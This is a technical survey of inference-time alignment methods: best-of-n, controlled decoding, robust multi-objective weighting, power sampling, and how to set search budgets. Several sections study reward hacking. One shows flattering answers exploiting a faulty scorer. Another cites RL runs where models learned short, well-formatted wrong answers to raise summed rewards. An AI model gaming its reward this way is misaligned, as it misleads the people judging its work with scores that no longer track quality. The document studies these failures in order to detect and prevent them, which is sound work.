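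The results were different for another pair of specialists, which Kurennoy and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. The training conversations came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences on the two qualities, and the labels came from two reward models. At equal weights, MH with 17 responses lowered the helpfulness score from 1.80 to 1.69 and raised the harmlessness score from −1.04 to −0.95. The weighted score fell slightly, as it did with 0.75 of the weight on helpfulness. With 0.25 on helpfulness, the change was too small to tell whether the weighted score had risen or fallen.

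Without any correction, changing the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.25 gives scores of 1.61 for helpfulness and −0.83 for harmlessness. Mixing those two settings to reach a helpfulness of 1.69 gives a harmlessness of about −0.92, slightly better than the corrected output. Judged by the reward models' scores, then, a developer could have matched the effect of getting closer to the product by changing the weight, which would have taken fewer resources.

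One reason is that the product maximises reward minus a KL penalty, not reward alone. Another may be that the specialists were imperfectly trained. Suppose there are three possible responses. The first specialist gives them probabilities of about 99%, 0.0001% and 1%, and the second gives them 0.0001%, 99% and 1%. Their equal-weight product returns the third response 83% of the time, because it is the only response to which both specialists give at least 1%. Suppose also that perfect training would have swapped the two small numbers in each specialist. Each specialist is only 0.09 nats from its optimum, yet the product of the perfectly trained specialists would return the third response about once in 200,000 requests.

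Kurennoy and colleagues prove that the product of the specialists can have an arbitrarily large error even when the specialists' average errors are small. Shi and colleagues give a guarantee for imperfect specialists, but only if their log-probabilities are close to optimal on every response. More Metropolis-Hastings (MH) steps don't help, because they converge to the product of the specialists with their errors included. Kurennoy and colleagues construct a case in which every additional response makes the weighted objective worse.

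The extra waiting time was modest. On one H200 graphics card, with one prompt at a time, generating three responses in parallel took 16–20% longer than generating one on GSM8K and about 11% longer on the conversations. Generating nine took 29–35% longer on GSM8K and 17–20% longer on the conversations. But the number of generated tokens grows in proportion to M, so on a busy server whose hardware is already fully used, three responses would probably take closer to three times as long as one.

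### Value functions: predict the reward of an unfinished response

The other way to reuse training across weightings is to leave the language model frozen and train a predictor of where a partial response is heading. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* defines the value V(h) of a partial response h as the average final reward if the frozen model finishes it. The next token v then has probability

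q(v | h) ∝ p(v | h) · exp(V(h, v)/β)

where (h, v) is the partial response with v added.

Values suit several objectives well because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. With one value function per objective, the value for any weighting is

V(h) = w₁V₁(h) + w₂V₂(h) + …

This rule does not multiply specialists together, so it avoids the bias from their later disagreements, but it has a different error. It is optimal for a token-by-token objective, and the paper acknowledges that RL on whole responses has a broader one. Sampling from the tilted distribution would require multiplying p(v | h) by the average of exp(r/β) over the possible continuations. The rule uses the exponential of the average instead, which can differ.

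Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have a value of 1, so Controlled Decoding scales their probabilities by the same factor. At β = 1, the tilted distribution multiplies the first by e¹ = 2.72 and the second by (e⁰ + e²)/2 = 4.19. Controlled Decoding therefore chooses risky openings less often than ideal RL would. Some developers may prefer this when safety is one of the objectives, although it means sampling from a different distribution than the one RL targets.

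There are two ways to train the value function. The simpler one generates complete responses with the frozen model, scores them and trains a network to predict the final score from each partial response. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average final score, which is V. The other, called CD-Q, trains the network so that the value of a partial response equals the average value after one more token, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities. CD-Q can learn from existing responses that the frozen model did not generate.

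The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 both as the frozen model and as the starting point for the value function. When the reward was response length, blockwise selection gave a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than PPO, DPO or IPO, another preference-training method. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses. Blockwise selection clearly beat PPO and IPO at the same KL divergence, while the token-by-token rule barely improved on them.

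Neither version matched best-of-n on that second task, probably because the value functions were weak. They agreed with human preferences on 63% of held-out pairs of complete responses, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them, and unfinished responses must be harder to judge.

The test with two objectives was small. Steering toward helpfulness and harmlessness alone made responses longer. Adding a value function that penalised length required no new training. It brought the length back to normal but lowered the win rate somewhat.

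The value functions also worked on two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, where they did about as well as best-of-n. They also worked on a DPO-trained version of the small model, where blockwise selection needed 8 candidates instead of 32 to get a similar result.

A developer can avoid training a value function by finishing each candidate several times with the frozen model and averaging the scores. The same continuations can also be used to estimate the factor needed for the tilted distribution, by averaging exp(r/β) instead of r. But they take many more tokens than the candidates themselves. For a 256-token response in blocks of 16, with 16 candidates per block and 8 continuations per candidate, the continuations take about 246,000 tokens, compared with 4,096 for the candidate blocks.

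### Letting the weights follow the worst-served objective

All these methods assume that somebody has chosen the weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* introduces RMOD, which recomputes them for every block so as to protect whichever objective is doing worst. It treats the choice as a game in which one player picks a distribution over the next block and an opponent picks the weights that make it look as bad as possible:

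max over q, min over w: E[w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …]/β − KL(q‖p)

For fixed weights, the best q is a tilted distribution over blocks. Substituting it leaves the opponent with a problem in the weights alone, which is to minimise

log E_p[exp((w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …)/β)]

This function is convex, so gradient descent leads to its global minimum. RMOD samples 16 candidate blocks, scores them with one value function per objective, adjusts the weights in a few steps, and keeps the block with the highest weighted value.

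In theory, the resulting weights equalise the objectives that receive any weight. If the candidates are the four answers to the drain question and β = 1, the weights are 0.78 on helpfulness and 0.22 on safety, and the tilted distribution averages 1.05 on both. But the algorithm's last step picks the candidate with the highest weighted value instead of sampling from that distribution. With these weights, it picks C, the acid instructions, which has a safety score of 0. B has the highest minimum score, but no weights can select it because it lies in a concave region of the front. Short blocks reduce the problem, since the weights can shift toward safety once a response starts to look unsafe. For whole responses, picking the candidate with the highest minimum score is simpler and does what the method's name describes.

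RMOD's main experiment used the 2-billion-parameter model gemma-2-2b-it on the helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. GPT-4o rated each response separately on the two qualities, and a response won if the lower of its two ratings was higher than the frozen model's lower rating.

| Method | Win rate on the worse objective | KL divergence from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | at most 27.7 |
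| Value functions, equal weights | 57.6% | at most 28.1 |
| GRPO on both rewards, equal weights | 54.6% | 336 |
| DPO on both rewards, equal weights | 52.8% | 0.5 |

Most of the gain came from using value functions at all. The adaptive weights added 1.5 points, about one standard error for a win rate measured on 1,000 prompts. The comparison with the RL baselines is also hard to trust. At 336 nats, the GRPO model had moved so far from its starting model that over-optimisation is likely, while the DPO model had hardly moved. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* limited its comparisons to 10 nats because larger values brought clear signs of overfitting.

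RMOD also had better worst-case scores from the reward models than MOD and rewarded soups at all six weightings tried, as did value functions with equal weights. MOD and rewarded soups both combined models trained with GRPO on single objectives. If those models had drifted as far as the two-objective GRPO model, the result reflects the models more than the methods of combining them.

The case for adaptive weights is stronger with more objectives. On a dataset with five objectives, equal weights improved four but lowered safety, while RMOD raised safety with little loss on the others. RMOD still outperformed equal weights with up to ten objectives, although the worst score fell for both methods as objectives were added.

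### What a new objective costs

Both approaches allow existing objectives to be reweighted without retraining, but adding an objective requires more training. MOD and its MH correction need another specialist, trained from the same base model with the same β and then run at every token. Kurennoy and colleagues kept the added computation fairly low by using adapters and 10,000 preference pairs per specialist in the conversation experiment. Controlled Decoding and RMOD need another value function, trained on scored responses from the frozen model. RMOD used 4 or 16 responses per training prompt, depending on the dataset.

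Blockwise selection with value functions took about three times as long as best-of-16 at run time. On one A100 graphics card, RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens and equal weights took 3.14, compared with 1.0 for best-of-16 and 0.32 for a single response. Best-of-n also needs only a scorer, so it remains the better way to find out whether an objective is worth having before training a specialist or a value function.

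## Setting the search budget and recognising failure

Every search method has a budget, such as the number of candidates in best-of-n or the number of steps in a Metropolis–Hastings (MH) chain. Raising the budget can fail to improve results for two reasons. If the scorer is wrong, more search finds more outputs that it wrongly scores highly, and the results get worse. If the base model almost never produces what the user wants, the search may not have reached it yet. Developers need to know which problem they have, because the first calls for less search and the second for more search or a different base model.

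### When more search makes results worse

Suppose a user asks for criticism of a business plan, and the base model gives three kinds of answer.

| Answer | Base probability | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland remarks | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Useful criticism | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Flattery | 0.1% | 5 | 0 |

The scorer misjudges only flattering answers. Its error averages 0.005 points over the base model's answers, which would barely show up in an ordinary accuracy test. But best-of-n returns a flattering answer whenever the pool contains one.

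| n | Useful criticism | Flattery | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.70 |
| 44 | 95% | 4% | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 3.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | about 100% | 5.00 |

The score keeps rising, while true quality peaks at n = 44 and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how overoptimization develops. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They steered a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with each smaller reward model, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked how the gold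 model scored the responses.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d·(a − b·d)

RL: R = d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and scorers. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how much the scorer's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results of a run up to n = 60,000.

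The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that value, or four times the KL divergence. The fall is slow as n increases because KL divergence grows only with log n. If the peak is at n = 100, the formula gives 86% of the peak gain at n = 10, 92% at n = 1,000 and 74% at n = 10,000. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore choose a smaller n, since a tenth of the computation still gives most of the gain.

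Larger scorers led to higher gold scores, and scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the search but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. RL needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to over-optimise, so equal KL divergence does not mean two methods have optimised equally hard. When gold scores were plotted against the small scorer's score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and RL peaked at a somewhat higher gold score. A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise it at any given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

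### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits DPO and its relatives, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. A general quadratic in d, the family that includes the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall seem more certain than the exact shape of either curve. Correcting the training objective for response length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

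The square root has a simple explanation. Suppose the true rewards of base-model responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any β, the penalised reward of a distribution q is at most β·log Z, which here equals μ + σ²/(2β). If q has a KL divergence of K from the base model, then

E[r] − μ ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), so the gain is at most σ√(2K). True reward can therefore rise by at most two standard deviations when K is two nats, and by at most four when K is eight.

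*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds a second limit, set by the data used to train the scorer. M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and only some fraction f of those are relevant to a new prompt. The gain is therefore also at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2fM)), however long the search runs. Beyond the point where the two limits meet, the scorer provides no more useful information, and extra search can only exploit the scorer's errors. The proof does not determine that point exactly, but it implies that ten times as many comparisons justify between three and ten times as many candidates.

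They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, the largest gain from best-of-n followed √(log M) closely (R² of 0.97 to 0.99). For the smallest scorer, log M fitted almost equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

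A scorer's accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to how much search it can withstand. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied text-generating language models as reward models in training. Those that reasoned before judging did better on static tests than those that answered at once, but usually worse as training rewards. Larger reward models gave better results, even when they were already larger than the model being trained.

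### Finding the peak with trusted judgements

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The proof assumes that no two responses have the same score and that true quality is bounded.

Their argument works with percentiles. If u is the percentile of a response among base-model responses ranked by score, best-of-n returns percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Let q(u) be the average true quality at that percentile. The expected quality is

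∫₀¹ q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Suppose quality equals u except in the top 5% of scores, where the responses exploit the scorer and have zero quality. The integral is then n/(n + 1) · 0.95ⁿ⁺¹, which rises from 0.45 at n = 1 to 0.62 at n = 4 and falls to 0.04 at n = 64. In general, if the top fraction f has zero quality, the best n is about 1/√f, or about ten candidates when f is 1%.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates q(u) from responses that have both a score and a trusted judgement, perhaps from a stronger model that would be impractical to run on every request. It then solves for the n at which the integral stops rising. For a tilted distribution, the corresponding condition is that score and true quality have zero covariance among the responses the method returns. People can easily check this by judging a sample of those responses. If the higher-scoring ones are no longer better,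 a smaller β will not help.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and small scorers trained on labels from a gold reward model. For some scorers, they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Where best-of-n over-optimised, the calibrated settings recovered the peak. Some scorers disagreed with the gold model throughout, and for those it was best not to search at all.

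With several objectives, the theorem applies to the true quality on each one, and the turning points can occur at different values of n. In the blocked-drain example with weights of 0.6/0.4, average helpfulness rises from 0.45 at n = 1 to 2.12 at n = 16, while average safety falls from 1.30 to 0.44. This shift reflects the weights rather than over-optimisation. Over-optimisation occurs when an objective's score rises while people judge that objective to be getting worse, or when such a scoring error makes the other objectives worse.

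### What a fixed β does about a wrong scorer

The score is r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the error. The tilted distribution multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β)·exp(e/β). An overrated response therefore gains an advantage of exp(e/β), which does not grow with the number of samples. Once an MH chain has converged, more steps do no further harm. This is consistent with the curves in which QAlign kept improving after best-of-n had started to decline.

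The error stays in the target, however, and the exponential can make it very large. These are the exact tilted distributions for the business plan:

| β | Useful criticism | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 1% |
| 1 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 93% |

No value of β gives more than about 21% useful criticism, although best-of-44 reaches 95% with the same scorer. The tilt depends on the size of the scores, so a 5-point error on a rare answer outweighs a 1-point advantage on a common one. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so the error does less damage here as long as n is moderate.

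Capping the score would fix this case. With a cap at 1 and β = 0.1, the tilted distribution gives useful criticism a 99% probability and flattery 1%. To set the cap, a developer has to know where the scorer stops being reliable, which trusted judgements of some very high-scoring responses would show.

### How one bad reward spends the others

A weighted sum fixes how much gain on one objective offsets a loss on another, and it counts scoring errors as much as real improvements. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, one undeserved point for helpfulness offsets a loss of 1.5 points for safety.

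In the drain example, response D suggests pouring in whatever is under the sink and deserves 0 on both objectives. Suppose its confident tone earns it a helpfulness score of 2. Its combined score is then 1.2, which beats the 1.0 of B, the drain cleaner with a short warning, although B is better on both objectives. Best-of-4 changes as follows:

| | Accurate scorer | D overrated by 2 |
|---|---|---|
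| Share of D | 0.05% | 40% |
| Combined score, as measured | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Helpfulness, as measured | 1.19 | 1.71 |
| Helpfulness, true | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Safety | 0.99 | 0.47 |

The combined score alone shows an improvement. Plotting each objective separately reveals that safety has halved, but helpfulness still appears to have risen in exchange. Only an independent judgement of helpfulness reveals that this apparent gain is false. Rules that do not let one objective compensate for another limit the damage. A minimum safety score of 1 excludes D. Maximising the lowest score also excludes D whenever the pool contains a B or an A with some helpfulness.

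In RL, the same thing can happen without a faulty scorer. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%, because the model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. Across three benchmarks, fixed weights lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 55.9% to 37.5%. A method that kept shifting weight toward lagging objectives instead raised it to 60.7%, but made formatting less consistent. Fixed weights do not always cause accuracy to collapse, and with a weaker starting model they nearly doubled it.

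*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains why models tend to pursue an easy reward at the expense of a harder one. A model can always be brief but can solve a hard problem only sometimes, so if both earn the same credit, a brief guess has the higher expected reward. In the paper's experiments, lowering the weight on the easy reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Rescaling each reward separately, as *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes, did not prevent it either. Crediting brevity only when the answer was correct did work, as it had in the GDPO experiments. With this method, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22% when the rewards were simply added.

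Search has a milder version of this problem. A weighted sum can still give a short wrong answer the same score as a long correct one. But a frozen model samples from the same distribution for every request, so short wrong answers cannot become more common with use, whereas they do during an RL run.

### When the base model almost never produces the answer

Coverage is the probability that a single sample from the base model is a desired response. If coverage is p, best-of-n needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of finding one. When p is 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 samples, and even a 50% chance requires 6,931. At 300 tokens per response, 30,000 samples use nine million tokens for a single request.

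Acceptable responses become rarer as objectives are added. If 5% of responses are acceptable on each of three objectives, and the three are independent, only one response in 8,000 is acceptable on all of them. Conflicts between objectives make such responses even rarer.

More search is a good response to poor coverage only while p is large enough for the budget. If n samples contain no acceptable response, p is probably below 3/n. Three hundred failures show only that p is probably below 1%, so it may be worth trying 3,000 samples. If those fail too, it usually makes more sense to change what the model proposes, by rewriting the prompt, choosing a stronger base model, selecting block by block or training the model. Changing β does not help. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* points out that concentrating soft best-of-n on the top response takes more than 1/p samples, because the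 pool has to contain that response. Combined models need very large pools for long responses for the same reason.

Poor coverage in an MH chain can be hard to detect. With whole-response proposals, the model takes 10,000 steps on average to first propose a response that has probability 1 in 10,000. Until then, the chain moves freely among ordinary responses, and its acceptance rate may be high. Several chains can also agree closely because they have all missed the same response.

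Repeated rejections are the more visible symptom, as in the drain example at small β. In the business plan example, the model proposes flattery once in 1,000 steps, and at β = 0.5 the chain then stays there for about 13,000 steps on average. A 200-step run has only an 18% chance of reaching flattery, but a run that does may contain little else. Someone has to read the answer to tell whether the chain is stuck on a rare excellent answer or on a scorer's mistake, because the acceptance rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

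### Both failures in one bound

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put scorer error and coverage into a single formula. Let π be the distribution one would like to sample from. They measure coverage by

C = the average of π(y)/p(y) over responses y drawn from π

If π is the base model restricted to acceptable responses, C is one divided by their total probability, so a large C means poor coverage. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on base-model responses and R the top of the reward range. Once n is somewhat larger than C, the expected true reward of best-of-n falls short of π's by at most a constant times

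R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √n·ε

Increasing n lowers the first term, the risk that the pool contains nothing good enough, but raises the second, the loss from the scorer's errors.

To derive the second term, let q be the distribution of responses that best-of-n returns. The average size of the scorer's error on these responses is the base-model average of (q/p)·|e|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the root-mean-square of q/p under the base model. Best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely as the base model does, so the base-model average of (q/p)² is at most n.

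Balancing the two terms gives a shortfall of order (C·ε²)^(1/3), ignoring the reward range and logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee a shortfall below about a quarter of √(C·ε²). If the scorer's error ε falls eightfold, this lower bound also falls eightfold, but the bound for best-of-n falls only fourfold. They construct cases in which best-of-n actually does this much worse, whatever the value of n.

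Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples from

p(y) · max{0, (r(y) − λ)/β}

where r is now the scorer's number and λ is set so that the probabilities add up to one. The probability of a response grows in proportion to its score above λ instead of exponentially. This distribution maximises the expected score minus a penalty on the average of q/p, the quantity that governs the cost of scorer errors. The algorithm draws n responses, finds the λ that makes their average weight one, then goes through the draws and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one accepted. The number of draws needed is roughly R/β, whereas sampling an exponential tilt in the same way can take exp(R/β).

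For the business plan, the exact distributions are:

| β | Useful criticism | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% |

At β = 0.1, the result is about as good as best-of-44. A larger n only brings the output closer to this row, whereas best-of-1,000 returns flattery most of the time. However, the method discounts every rare, very high score in the same way, even when the score is accurate. If the 5-point answer had really been worth 5, pessimistic sampling at β = 0.1 would still have returned it only 5% of the time.

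In experiments with the small model Phi-3-Mini, Huang and colleagues compared pessimistic sampling at its best β with best-of-8,192. With the weakest scorer, best-of-n lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6% relative to the base model, while pessimistic sampling raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest scorer, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimistic sampling by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks and scorers were not statistically significant, and the comparison favours pessimistic sampling because Huang and colleagues tuned β but not n. They suspect that best-of-n suits tasks with only right and wrong answers, because the theory predicts that a well-chosen n is already close to optimal for such tasks. The stronger argument for pessimistic sampling is that a poorly chosen search budget does less harm.

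### Choosing n from logged responses

HedgeTune needs trusted judgements of many responses, but a company that uses a model through an API may have only a log with one response and one user rating per prompt. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate from such a log how well best-of-n would have performed.

Best-of-n returns a response with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F and F⁻ are the chances that a fresh response scores no higher, or strictly lower. The base probability of the response is F − F⁻ if no two responses share a score. So best-of-n makes the response

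w = (Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ) / (F − F⁻)

times as likely as the base model does. In the drain example at n = 4, w is 3.7 for C and 0.003 for D, so a logged rating of C should count 3.7 times and a rating of D hardly at all. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate F and F⁻ by generating a pool of extra responses to each logged prompt and scoring them, with no need for token probabilities.

Weighted ratings alone are noisy, so the method also uses a model that predicts ratings. For each prompt, it takes the average predicted rating of the best-of-n winner, then adds w times the difference between the actual and predicted ratings of the logged response. This second term corrects the predictor's errors on average. The same pool of responses can be used for every n up to the pool's size.

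The estimate is imprecise for large n because almost all the weight goes to a few top-ranked responses. In a log of 3,973 prompts, the estimate for n = 256 was about as precise as one from 25 ordinary ratings. Picking the n with the highest estimate would often select one whose estimate was high by chance. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single response, with a margin wide enough to hold for all candidate values of n at once. They pick the n with the highest bound, or keep n = 1 if no bound is above zero.

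They tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with two scorers, the older OASST model and the stronger Skywork model. The table gives the average change in accuracy relative to a single response, in percentage points.

| Model and scorer | Always n = 256 | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
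| Gemma-2-2B, OASST | 4.23 | 4.51 | 3.98 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | 3.11 | 2.91 | 2.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 15.92 | 15.07 | 14.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | 23.71 | 22.91 | 20.57 |

In the first row, any search lowers accuracy. Picking the n with the highest estimate gave a harmful n in 73% of trials, and using the lower bound instead reduced this to 14%. That is still high for a rule with a no-harm guarantee, but the guarantee holds only for large logs. At n = 256, the nominal 95% intervals for this model and scorer contained the true value only 85% of the time. Allowing n up to 512 raised the harm rate to 33%, so it is safer to exclude values of n that the log can't support. With the good scorer, using the lower bound gave up between one and three points.

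The weight w depends only on how the combined score ranks a response, so if users or auditors have also rated the logged responses for safety, a developer can use the same weights to estimate the effect of best-of-n on safety. The developer can then require the lower bound on the helpfulness effect to be positive and rule out any n where the lower bound on the safety effect is worse than a tolerable loss.

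### Telling the two failures apart

A fairly direct way to tell the two failures apart is to take some prompts for which search gives poor results, get a good answer to each from an expert or a stronger model, and score it alongside the responses that search found. If the scorer ranks the good answer first, search would have returned it if the base model had produced it, so the problem is coverage. If the scorer prefers a response that people consider worse, the problem is the scorer, and a larger budget will not help. With several objectives, the individual scores also show which scorer is at fault.

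A developer can use the same answers to test an MH chain by starting one chain from the good answer and others from ordinary responses. If the first chain's score stays much higher, the others have not explored enough, even if they agree with one another.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises with the budget while held-out judgement falls | Over-optimisation | Smaller n or larger β; capped scores or pessimistic sampling; a better scorer |
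| No response passes, and a good reference answer outscores the whole pool | Poor coverage | More samples if p allows it; otherwise a new prompt, a stronger base model or training |
| The combined score rises while one objective falls, and held-out judges see the expected gain on the others | A trade-off that the weights ask for | Different weights, or a minimum score for the objective that falls |
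| The combined score rises while one objective falls, and held-out judges see no gain on the others | An error in one reward is paying for losses elsewhere | Repair that scorer; meanwhile, a minimum score on the others |
| An MH chain rejects nearly every proposal | β is small for the spread of scores, or the chain is stuck on a rare high score | Read the current response; then a larger β or chains at several temperatures |
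| The acceptance rate is high but the main recommendation never changes | Revisions affect only the later text | More early cuts or complete rewrites |
| Independent chains give different kinds of answer | The chains have not converged | More steps, better proposals or chains at several temperatures |
| Chains agree, but one started from a good reference answer scores much higher | All the others have missed the same region | Treat as poor coverage |

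## Sampling without a reward model: how it compares with RL on reasoning

*Reasoning with Sampling*, by Karan and Du, is the best-known test of search against RL, and it uses no scorer. It samples from a frozen model's distribution raised to a power and compares the results with GRPO on mathematics, programming and science questions. The sampler came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming. Other groups later repeated the comparison on harder problems, and RL did much better.

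### Sharpening whole responses

The power distribution is

π(y) = p(y)^α / Z, with α > 1

If one response is twice as likely as another under the base model p, it is 16 times as likely under p^α with α = 4. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show that p^α is a tilted distribution. Since p^α = p · exp((α − 1) · log p), the reward is the model's own log-probability, and β is 1/(α − 1), or one third at α = 4. The method therefore helps only if the model's more likely responses also tend to be correct.

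Lowering the temperature raises each next-token probability to a power separately, so it is a different operation, though it looks similar. Suppose a model writes two tokens and never produces the sequence aa.

| Sequence | Base model | Temperature 1/2 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 45% | 40% | 57% |
| ba | 27.5% | 30% | 21% |
| bb | 27.5% | 30% | 21% |

In this example, the model assigns probability 0.45 to the sequence ab and 0.275 to each of two sequences that start with b. Lowering the temperature makes ab rarer, even though it is the most likely sequence, because temperature sampling compares the first tokens, and 0.55² for b is larger than 0.45² for a. The power distribution squares the probabilities of complete sequences before adding them, which favours a, with 0.45² = 0.203 against 2 × 0.275² = 0.151 for b. At α = 4 the gap widens, and ab has a probability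 of 31% under temperature sampling and 78% under the power distribution. Karan and Du argue that this matters for reasoning, where a wrong step can seem likely because it has many continuations, even if each is unlikely.

Temperature sampling loses the factor

z = the sum of p(v | h)^α over all possible next tokens v

because it divides by z at every step. In the example, z is 1 after a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after b. Combining specialists token by token causes the same kind of error.

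### The block-by-block algorithm

Karan and Du's sampler is a form of Metropolis–Hastings (MH) that builds the response in blocks:

1. Extend the current text by one block of 192 tokens, sampling at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and regenerate everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Accept or reject the new version with the MH rule, using p^α as the target.
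4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1 until the response is complete.

With proposals at temperature 1/α, most terms in the acceptance rule cancel. If both versions fill the block, what remains is

a = min{1, (product of z along the new ending) / (product of z along the old ending)}

So the proposals do most of the sharpening, and the accept-or-reject step supplies the factor that temperature sampling leaves out. In the two-token example, when each proposal rewrites the whole sequence, the share of ab rises from 40% to 52% after one step and 56% after two, close to the target of 57%.

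Regenerating from a random cut replaces half the text on average, so for N steps per block, block size B and response length T, the sampler generates about N·T²/(4B) tokens. For the average MATH500 response of 679 tokens, this is 8.84 times as many as ordinary generation. The estimate leaves out the first drafts and some of the revisions, and a fuller formula in *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) gives about 12 times. *Power-SMC* also reports waiting times 16 to 28 times as long as for ordinary generation, because the steps must run one after another. The number of tokens generated grows with the square of the response length, so long reasoning takes especially large amounts of computation.

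### The original comparison with GRPO

Karan and Du trained their GRPO models on problems from the MATH dataset, so MATH500 tests the skill that RL trained. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, GPQA has 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, and AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 general requests with GPT-4-turbo's. The first three columns show single-response accuracy in percent, and the last shows the win rate.

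| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
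| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

For the two Qwen models, GRPO led on MATH500 by less than four points, and power sampling led on HumanEval by four to six. That is a strong result for a method that uses no training data or scorer. Power sampling's 60-point lead on HumanEval with Phi is much weaker evidence for the method, because the RL run failed on that model, hardly improving its mathematics and making its programming worse.

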